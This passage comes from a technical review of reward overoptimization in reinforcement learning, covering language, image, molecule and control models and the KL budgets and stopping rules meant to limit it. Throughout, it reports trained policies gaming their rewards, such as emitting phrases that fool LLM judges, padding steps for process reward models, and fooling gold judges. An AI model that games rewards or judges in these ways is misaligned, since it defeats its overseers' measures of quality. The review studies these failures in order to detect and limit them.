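A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two problems by training the same policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and science questions.

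Judging errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, most often one of two required facts. In 34.6% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it checked too loosely, for example by accepting any statement on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same and stayed stable during training.

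The weak judge became less reliable as the policy learned. On medical questions, the share of its newly awarded credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%, whereas the strong judge showed no such trend. Quality, as scored by the gold judge (a panel of three frontier models), peaked in mid-training with the weak judge and near the end with the strong one.

However, a stronger judge could not make up for flaws in the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared whole answers without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The strong judge still cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions, and from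 1.65 to 0.31 on science.

In HealthBench's own rubrics, 76.1% of the weight also rewards including something, so the benchmark shares much of the training reward's bias. The rise in HealthBench score with the strong judge may partly reflect that bias. Without human ratings, the experiment can't show which measure is closer to true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

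Judges that only mark answers right or wrong can fail more abruptly. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed, most of them settling on empty answers within about 170 steps.

Higher accuracy on a fixed test doesn't prevent a grader from failing during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several graders for math training and checked their rewards against GPT-4o's. A 1.5-billion-parameter grader, fine-tuned to verify answers, scored well on the fixed test. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's, and training eventually collapsed. Neither the rule-based checker nor the same grader without fine-tuning showed this instability.

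That comparison favors rules, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that rubric rewards held up longer. On many benchmarks, training with verifiable rewards improved the policy early, but performance then leveled off or fell. Gains from a reward built on finer-grained rubrics lasted longer. No single checkpoint combined all of those gains.

Training against reasoning judges may shift exploitation to other judges rather than prevent it. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge too, but partly by fooling it. They won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a standard benchmark.

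### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It can locate errors in a long argument and avoid rewarding a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. But it also gives the policy more scores to exploit. For instance, if the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy can increase it by adding steps that look valid.

*Checking the Checkers* suggests that these reward models often reward the appearance of reasoning. After GRPO training against one of them, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's answers. In another experiment, which used a process reward model to reward whole solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

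The same team avoided the exploitation by using the process reward model only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong. In that case, the final-answer checker gives every sample the same score, so only the step scores can distinguish between them, and they can never rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

### Rewards from the model itself

A self-generated reward needs no answer key. With *majority vote*, the policy answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a point. *Self-certainty* rewards the policy for concentrating its probability on a few possible next tokens. Other self-generated rewards favor low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) or a high probability for the whole answer.

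Rewarding answers that match the majority vote can produce mostly correct rewards even when the majority answer is wrong. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of individual rewards were. Wrong answers vary, so most of them don't match a wrong majority answer and correctly receive no reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what repeated voting does to a single problem. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy for that reward has

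p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the probability of a 40% majority answer rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The policy becomes certain of whichever answer it favored at first, right or wrong. He et al. used an entropy reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems, and its most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

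This mechanism alone would not make overall accuracy collapse. The policy would become more reliable on problems where the majority answer is correct and would keep getting the others wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to changes that affect all answers alike, such as a preference for one value. These changes earn reward on every problem, so they receive more reward than a change specific to one problem. In the extreme case, the policy gives the same answer to every problem.

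The number of training problems affects whether a model exploits a majority-vote reward. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with this reward for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model began exploiting the reward with 512 or more. With 32 problems, they measured a KL divergence of only 0.057. This is probably an average per token, since raising the majority answer's probability from 50% to near certainty takes at least ln 2 = 0.69 nats per answer. Even when nearly all the majority answers in a set of 32 problems were wrong, scores on two other math benchmarks improved.

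On about 17,000 problems, training with majority vote at first matched or beat training with known answers, but then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. He et al. tuned the settings extensively, but even the most stable ones collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Of the five self-generated rewards they compared on the same model, each tuned separately, majority vote and self-certainty lasted longest. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, which makes the next token easy to predict.

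The starting model strongly affects how long these rewards stay accurate. He et al. trained seven models with settings that speed up collapse, and the share of accurate rewards fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with known answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found large differences between models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable on math with majority vote but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on math with both rewards, and so did Qwen2.5-1.5B on science. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when such training works as unsettled.

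Some outside verification helps a great deal. In one experiment reviewed in *Checking the Checkers*, the majority answer earned a reward only if a formal proof confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when rewards were based on known answers.

### How long each reward lasted

Rows with the same letter come from one experiment on one policy, so they can be compared with each other. Rows marked X can't be compared with any other row.

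| Group | Reward | Policy | Optimization before decline | Measure of true quality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rule-based math checker | One policy on math problems | No separation from GPT-4o | GPT-4o | *From Accuracy to Robustness* |
| A | Fine-tuned model as checker | Same | About 450 iterations | GPT-4o | *From Accuracy to Robustness* |
| B | Rubrics, weak judge | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 200 steps | HealthBench | Mahmoud and colleagues |
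| B | Rubrics, strong judge | Same | No decline by the last checkpoint | HealthBench | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| C | Majority vote or self-certainty | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | No collapse in one pass, about 250 steps | Math benchmarks | He and colleagues |
| C | Entropy or answer probability | Same | Less than one pass | Math benchmarks | He and colleagues |
| D | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Stable | Math accuracy | *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* |
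| D | Self-certainty | Same | About 200 steps | Math accuracy | *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* |
| E | Verifiable, 16 samples per prompt | 1.5-billion-parameter model | About 3,000 steps | Math benchmarks | Liu and colleagues |
| E | Verifiable, 512 samples per prompt | Same | Still improving after 3,000 steps | Math benchmarks | Liu and colleagues |
| X | Verifiable, math | 8-billion-parameter model | No decline in 7,400 steps | Held-out problems, same kind of checker | Khatri and colleagues |
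| X | Mostly verifiable, several tasks | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Chat lower by step 750; math still rising at 2,300 | AlpacaEval; AIME | *Olmo 3* |
| X | Incomplete logic checker | Language model on logic tasks | About 250 steps | Stricter logic checker | *Checking the Checkers* |
| X | Reward model, PPO | Language model | Between 79 and 158 steps | Human ratings | *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF* |
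| X | Reward model, best-of-n | 1.4-billion-parameter model | No clear decline by n = 12,500 (8.4 nats) with clean labels | Gold reward model | Coste and colleagues |
| X | Right-or-wrong LLM judge | Language model on math problems | Within about 170 steps in most collapsed runs | Known answers | *Checking the Checkers* |
| X | Process reward model | 1.5-billion-parameter model | Collapse, no step given | GSM8K | *Checking the Checkers* |

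The two runs in group E used the same reward but different recipes, and one declined while the other improved. Self-certainty lasted about as long as majority vote in group C but a much shorter time in group D, so the ranking of two rewards can change with the policy. The longest run in the table used a verifiable reward, but another run with a verifiable reward went wrong after about 250 steps.

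None of the groups tests a rule-based checker, a preference-trained reward model, a rubric judge and a self-generated reward on the same policy. The evidence also relies heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

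## Breakdown in image generation, molecular design and simulated control

Overoptimization also occurs when the outputs are images, molecules or the movements of simulated cars. Image models are trained most like language models, because they also start from a pretrained policy and developers often use GRPO. In molecular design, researchers usually limit how far an output may be from the data used to build the reward, not from an earlier policy. Control policies often learn from scratch, so there may be no reference policy.

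### Image generation

Most of the image generators in these experiments are *flow* models, which turn random noise into an image over a series of small steps. The starting noise fully determines the image, but GRPO needs random variation at each step to learn from. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore added a little fresh noise at every step. Each step then draws the next, cleaner image from a bell curve around a predicted mean, and the KL divergence for that step is

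KL = ‖m − m_ref‖² / (2s²)

Here m is the policy's mean, m_ref is the reference policy's mean, and s is the standard deviation of the added noise. Halving the noise quadruples the KL for the same difference in means, so a KL budget in nats that was set for text can't be reused for images.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model with 2.5 billion parameters, separately on three rewards. GenEval uses an object detector to check the number, color and position of objects. The text reward compares the writing in the image with the requested words, character by character. PickScore is a reward model trained on human comparisons of images. To look for damage, they generated images from a separate set of prompts and scored them with DeQA, which detects blur, noise and similar distortions, and ImageReward, another model of human preferences.

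| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

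Without a KL penalty, training on the two rule-based rewards, GenEval and the text reward, damaged the images, while training on the reward model apparently did not. The rule-based rewards each check one attribute, so the rest of the image can deteriorate without lowering the reward. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) found a similar difference in models that need only a few steps per image. Training on PickScore improved most of the other quality measures, while training on a text reward had mixed effects.

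But training on PickScore without the penalty made the images much less varied. Different starting noise led to nearly the same picture, in a single style. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this loss of variety "preference mode collapse". DeQA and ImageReward can't detect it because they score one image at a time.

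In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), human raters also judged Stable Diffusion 3 to have lower image quality after training on PickScore than before, although they found its images more attractive. The version trained on text followed the requested wording better than the original model but was less attractive.

Automatic scores miss many visible faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which only one had a flaw, such as a duplicated limb or a bent tennis racket. DeQA scored the clean image higher in 51% of pairs, about chance, and ImageReward did so in 66%. Although a large drop in these scores is a clear warning, steady scores are weak evidence that the images are still sound.

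### What the KL penalty changed

With the KL penalty, Liu and colleagues reached almost the same training rewards while keeping image quality and variety, though training took longer. They conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on text, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward. Both results can hold, because Liu and colleagues compared models with equal proxy rewards, not equal KL. Past the peak in gold reward, a penalized policy that reaches the same proxy reward as an unpenalized one at a lower KL should have a higher gold reward.

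*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained the same image model on GenEval for 2,000 steps with and without the penalty. The penalty limited gains on the trained reward, with the GenEval score reaching 0.81 with it and 0.94 without it, but image quality was better. The score on HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, rose from 9.70 to 10.17 with the penalty and fell to 6.91 without it.

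He and colleagues then applied the penalty only where the reward looked unreliable. For each image, they compared its rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other reward models, and penalized the roughly 10% of images that the training reward overrated most. They also replaced the reference policy with the current policy from time to time, and gave extra credit to good images that differed from the others in their group. After 2,000 steps, the model scored 0.95 on GenEval and 9.27 on HPSv3, and its images were more varied than the untrained model's.

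Their method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. When they extended a run on the text reward from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. Replacing the reference policy also means that KL measures the distance from a recent policy, and the total distance from the original model can keep growing.

### Damage from the training method

Some of the breakdown comes from the training method rather than the reward. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that in flow models, GRPO's clipping rule never limited the updates that made high-scoring images more likely. They corrected the rule and evened out the size of updates across the steps that produce an image. Their gold score is the average of three image-quality models, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1.

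| Training reward | Step | Gold score, original method | Gold score, corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 480 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| GenEval | 1,860 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| PickScore | 1,020 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

None of these runs used a KL penalty, and the two methods ended with nearly equal training rewards. Human raters also preferred the corrected method when they compared 100 pairs of images for each of the text and GenEval tasks. The correction removed almost all of the loss from the text reward but less than a third of the loss from GenEval. With PickScore, the original method produced distorted bodies and almost identical faces across images, which the gold score again did not reflect.

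McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, point to another source of damage. Flow-GRPO trains the policy toward the random noise that preceded a good image, and most of that noise was unrelated to the reward. They argue that these irrelevant changes build up into artifacts over many updates and limit how long training can continue. Their method generates two similar images and moves the policy along the difference between them, toward the one with the higher reward. This reached higher rewards with fewer artifacts.

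The order in which rewards fail can also change with the model. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, which generates an image token by token, as a language model generates text. With a human-preference reward called HPS, their measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. With an object detector as the reward, they could follow the run for about 3,000 steps, although image quality and preference scores fell during that time.

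### Several rewards for one image model

Training on several rewards can prevent some of these losses. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) describes a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on five rewards: PickScore, two other learned scores, GenEval and text. After 1,700 iterations it scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text. ImageReward, which was not a training reward, rose from 0.85 to 1.49. But the measures not used in training were all learned scores of single images, so they could have missed a loss of variety. *PromptRL* (2026) reports that one model trained on GenEval, text and PickScore together scored only slightly below models trained on a single reward.

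Adding a reward helps only if it covers what the others miss. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector, the scores were more stable, but the images still had unnatural colors, as well as malformed objects that neither reward reliably penalized. They then used about 200 example images to build a reward that detects such artifacts. Adding it to the combination raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52.

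Some developers use several rewards in a single training run but score each prompt with only one. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) and *Mage-Flow* (2026) both describe image models trained this way, with rewards such as text accuracy or aesthetic quality.

### Molecular design

Drug designers use machine learning models to predict the properties of molecules that nobody has made yet. These models are reliable mainly for molecules similar to their training data, a range that chemists call the *applicability domain*. A search that only maximizes predicted properties can leave that range and find molecules whose high scores are errors.

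Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, introduced a method called DyRAMO to keep the search within the range where the predictors are reliable. They looked for molecules that block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. Separate predictors estimated how strongly a molecule blocks EGFR, how well it withstands metabolism, and how easily it crosses cell membranes.

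They measured distance with *Tanimoto similarity*, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. For each predictor, the method finds the training molecule most similar to the candidate and compares that similarity, s, with a limit, ρ. With equal weights, the reward for a candidate is

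reward = (v₁ × v₂ × v₃)^(1/3) if s ≥ ρ for all three predictors, and 0 otherwise

where each v is a predicted property converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the three values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The reward is 0.71 if the molecule is within all three limits. If it is outside even one, the reward is 0.

Setting the limits is difficult because the predictors learned from different molecules. Strict limits may leave no molecule that satisfies all three, and loose ones let in unreliable predictions. DyRAMO therefore adjusts the limits by trial:

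1. Choose a limit for each predictor.
2. Run a full search for molecules under those limits.
3. Multiply a score for the strictness of the limits by the average reward of the best 10% of molecules.
4. Use the results so far to choose more promising limits, and repeat.

Each series of trials tested 40 of about 500,000 possible combinations of limits. The best limits were 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for metabolic stability and 0.43 for membrane permeability. A user can also ask for greater reliability on one property. When Yoshizawa and colleagues gave priority to blocking EGFR, the average limit for the EGFR predictor rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

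Without limits, the search found molecules with good predicted properties that looked nothing like known EGFR drugs, whereas the molecules it found with limits shared a characteristic structure with those drugs. This comparison is partly circular, since the limits require similarity to the training data, which includes known EGFR blockers. In a better test, Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data, and the search still produced one of them, gefitinib. In another test, the search rediscovered removed molecules that laboratory measurements had already shown to be potent. They did not make or test any new molecules, so the experiment can't show how much true quality the limits preserved.

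Like a KL budget for text, these limits keep optimization where the reward is more likely to be accurate. But a KL budget still allows an occasional extreme output, while DyRAMO checks each molecule and gives no reward to any outside the limits. DyRAMO also allows the search to move far from its usual outputs, as long as the predictors were trained on similar molecules.

Similarity doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, however. A small structural change sometimes greatly alters a molecule's activity, which chemists call an *activity cliff*. Because of these cliffs, a molecule can be well within the limits and still have a badly wrong score. The method also becomes harder to use with more rewards. With 13 predicted properties, most of the limits had to be low.

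### Simulated control

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how breakdown depends on a policy's capability. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They then trained policies of different sizes on each proxy. In some cases, the largest policy had hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest.

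| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as policies grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No decline |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Abrupt drop |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | No decline |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Abrupt drop |
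| Atari | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No decline |
| Atari | Adds a penalty for shooting | No decline |
| Blood sugar | Counts health risk instead of financial cost | Decline without an abrupt drop |

The abrupt drops came from changes in strategy. When the traffic proxy rewarded average speed, small policies merged their cars onto the highway and slowed other traffic slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp, the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later described. In the COVID simulation, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political downside of acting earlier.

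The blood sugar policies changed more smoothly. Larger policies lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. The true reward fell only because Pan and colleagues based it on the patient's expected cost, so a patient who cared more about health than money would prefer the larger policies.

Forms of capability other than size also mattered. In traffic, giving the policy more precise control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the Atari game, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger policies had shown no decline in true reward on such a proxy.

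A strong correlation between proxy and true reward did little to prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. It was usually lower the second time but still clearly positive, even for proxies that led to hacking.

They also tested whether distance from a trusted policy could reveal the bad ones. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized one that behaved acceptably, and they compared its choice of actions with another policy's in the same situations. In one traffic task, one measure of distance ranked a bad policy as farther away than an acceptable one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure was right only 53% of the time for the proxy that rewarded average speed, and 45% of the time in the COVID task. Other measures did better on those two tasks and worse elsewhere. Each task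 had only 10 to 23 policies, so these percentages are rough.

Later, the robot study by Luo and colleagues showed that hacking can also spread while overall success rises, with no drop to detect.

### Comparison with language models

| Domain | Reference | Measure of distance | Observed decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Policy before optimization | KL divergence over answers | Often gradual, but some exploits spread suddenly |
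| Image models | Pretrained image model, sometimes replaced during training | KL divergence over image-making steps | Mostly gradual, with a collapse in one Janus-Pro run |
| Molecular design | Training data of each predictor | Similarity to the nearest training molecule | Not measured |
| Simulated control | None in training; a trusted policy for later checks | Difference in choice of actions | Abrupt for four proxies, smoother for one |

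The abrupt drops in simulated control can't be compared directly with the curves for text. Pan and colleagues compared separate policies of increasing size, whereas the text curves show what happens as a policy of fixed size is optimized further. A drop between two sizes doesn't mean that true reward fell suddenly while either policy was training.

Policy size also seems to have a less consistent effect in language models, where studies disagree about the direction of the effect. This may be because a pretrained language model can often produce an exploit before training begins, while a control policy that starts from scratch must first learn how.

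Language models can also change suddenly during training when one exploit replaces other behavior, as happened with most of the biases planted in CHERRL. Gradual decline is more likely when a reward slightly overrates many outputs, such as blurry images that contain the right text. A later exploit can therefore spread quickly even if the curve was smooth early in training.

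## KL budgets and rules for stopping

A developer can limit overoptimization by setting a numerical limit in advance on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, or by watching the run and stopping it when the true reward seems to have peaked. The second method requires some evidence about the true reward, even if indirect.

### Penalties, budgets and targets

With a *KL penalty*, training maximizes

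average proxy reward − c × KL

The coefficient c sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL. The same c can lead to different KLs, depending on how widely the rewards are spread. If the proxy rewards of the reference policy's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy for this objective has a KL of σ²/(2c²). With c = 0.5, that is 2 nats when σ = 1 and 8 nats when σ = 2, so doubling the spread quadruples the KL. GRPO removes much of this dependence by rescaling rewards within each group. But when all the answers in a group score nearly the same, the rescaling magnifies small differences in reward relative to the penalty.

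A *hard KL budget* limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy to K nats, instead of setting a penalty coefficient. For an ideal optimizer, every budget that restricts the policy gives the same policy as some penalty coefficient. Best-of-n has a built-in budget because n limits the KL. In reinforcement learning, the developer can measure KL during training and keep the last checkpoint whose KL is below K.

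An *adaptive penalty* adjusts its coefficient c during training to keep the KL near a target. After each batch, it raises c if the measured KL is above the target and lowers c if it is below. Suppose the rule changes c by a tenth of the relative error. If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error is 50%, so c rises by 5%. Eighteen such steps would multiply c by only 2.4, while in CHERRL the share of high-scoring answers showing one of the planted biases tripled in the same number of steps. An adaptive penalty also pushes the policy further from the reference model when the KL is below the target, even if the true reward has already peaked.

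All three tools rely on KL to track the damage from optimization. They fail if a policy can do serious harm while KL stays small, for instance by producing, on rare occasions, an output that the reward signal greatly overrates.

### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. They compared penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, at roughly the value the unpenalized run had at the same KL, so its effect on the gold reward was like stopping early.

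Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

If a penalty and early stopping are equivalent, early stopping is easier to tune. A single unpenalized run with saved checkpoints covers a range of distances, while each penalty strength needs its own run. But with a penalty, the policy can settle at a particular distance, so the exact stopping step matters less.

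Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons might allow a larger budget. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds of training, each with a new reward model and each covering an equal share of the total distance d. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. They didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the original formula breaks down at short distances.

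### How large a budget can the data support?

Fitting a curve shows where a reward's peak is, but only after someone has optimized past it. Aouad and colleagues instead derive a budget from the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. Their theoretical model has a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Apart from constants, the largest possible gain in true reward then grows as

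σ√(min(ln(pM), K))

This formula comes from two upper limits. The first is the bell-curve limit, σ√(2K), on the gain from K nats. Its proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, a bound that is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gives only an average reward. At best, the policy can pick the best of about 2pM draws from the bell curve, so the expected gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

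Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get fairly close to these limits. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats of KL divergence. With noisy labels, it can rank answers by the share of comparisons they win, and the loss from ranking errors shrinks toward zero as M grows.

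They advise letting K grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500, so the budget grows by ln 500, or about 6.2 nats, whatever the value of p. The possible gain grows more slowly, with the square root of the budget. If p = 1, ln(pM) rises from 6.4 to 12.6, but the possible gain rises by only about 40%.

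The theory is more useful for describing this growth than for setting a budget. The policy that Aouad and colleagues construct stops gaining at ln(p√(2M)) nats, while the upper limit is ln(1 + 2pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, these values are 2.0 and 8.7 nats, but p is an abstraction that developers can't measure directly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the lower value grows by 3.1 nats instead of 6.2. The theory also doesn't show when further optimization becomes harmful. In their construction, the proxy is the best estimate the data allow, so exceeding the budget adds no gain but does no harm.

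Their experiments support slow growth with M. Across all ten settings, √(ln M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while formulas based on M or √M never explained more than about 80%. But in at least five settings, a statistical test couldn't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. If the peak gain grew with ln M, the budget would have to grow with (ln M)², because the gain can grow no faster than √K.

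These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. Best-of-n reached only about 8 nats. The other selection method reweighted the same stored answers, so Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy. An extra 6.2 nats might improve results much less in reinforcement learning, which needs more KL for the same gain.

### Training without a KL term

Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove it entirely when training a 30-billion-parameter model in stages with GRPO. They say this simplifies the objective to a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which each output's relative reward directly sets how much to raise or lower its probability. For stability, they generate new outputs from the current policy before every update.

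A KL penalty also has drawbacks. Computing it requires running the reference policy on every output, and it can limit how much the reward increases, as it did in the image experiments by He and colleagues. If a reward stays accurate however far the policy moves from the reference, there is little reason to accept that limit.

The Nemotron team kept a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03 when training against a model of human preferences, to preserve the policy's other abilities. This is consistent with learned rewards needing tighter limits than verifiable ones. But the team used no penalty when an LLM judge graded answers to questions about long documents.

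Without the KL penalty, the number of steps and the evaluation results limit optimization. The Nemotron team trained for about 180 steps on instruction following, 70 on a mixture of tasks, and 30 each on human preferences and long documents. They stopped the long-document training because the number of tokens the policy generated began to grow rapidly.

### Stopping when the training reward levels off

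The cheapest stopping rule uses only the training reward. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, stop when recent progress becomes a small share of total progress:

(r_t − r_(t−k)) / (r_t − r_1) ≤ δ

Here r_t is the average reward at step t, k is the number of steps to look back, and δ is a small threshold. Suppose the reward rose from 0.30 at the start to 0.58 at step t − k and 0.60 at step t. The last k steps produced 0.02 of the total gain of 0.30, or 7%, so a threshold of 10% would end the run. In math training with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, 70% to 80% of the gain in reward came before the plateau, which began about a fifth of the way through training.

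This rule needs no access to the true reward, but it is meant to save computation. If the proxy reward keeps rising while quality falls, training continues. The rule can prevent hacking that begins only after real progress has stopped, as in two of Khalifa and colleagues' runs, but not hacking that begins earlier.

### Stopping when a held-out evaluation falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run after two consecutive drops in a held-out evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. The rule is designed for shared computing clusters, where ending a declining run frees processors for other jobs.

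The test used a simulator with artificial training curves. Most of the simulated jobs trained against a model of human preferences. In 60% of those jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, quality kept rising apart from noise.

| Stopping rule | Share of declining runs stopped | Share of stops that were correct | Share of other jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
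| Two drops in the held-out evaluation | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |

The last column makes all three rules look slightly safer than they are. The fixed-point rule stops every preference-training job, healthy or not, so the jobs behind its 64.5% must include other types that it never stops. If only healthy preference-training jobs were counted, EvalStop's error rate would be about 2%.

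EvalStop works better when evaluations are precise and frequent. In simulations with declines of 0.10 to 0.30 points, the rule caught 88.9% of declining runs and stopped 7.2% of the others when the noise in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.05. At 0.12, it caught 69.6% and stopped 14.0%. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation. Evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because a run usually ends before the score can drop twice.

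The rule requires repeated measurements of something close to the true reward. An evaluation may share a bias with the training reward, as GPT-4 did in the length-bias experiment by Li, Chang and colleagues, in which case its score may never drop. Different evaluations can also rank checkpoints differently. In one preference-training run by the Nemotron team, the score on difficult technical prompts fell from 81.7 to 80.7 between steps 100 and 160, while the creative-writing score rose from 68.6 to 71.2.

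Noise also affects the choice of checkpoint. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so a developer should retest the selected checkpoint on new questions. EvalStop has not yet been tested on real training curves, whose errors may be correlated from one evaluation to the next. Zhang and colleagues expect such errors to cause more false alarms.

### Choosing n for best-of-n

In best-of-n, choosing n takes the place of deciding when to stop training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the value of n beyond which true reward declines. The paper's method, HedgeTune, finds this threshold from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

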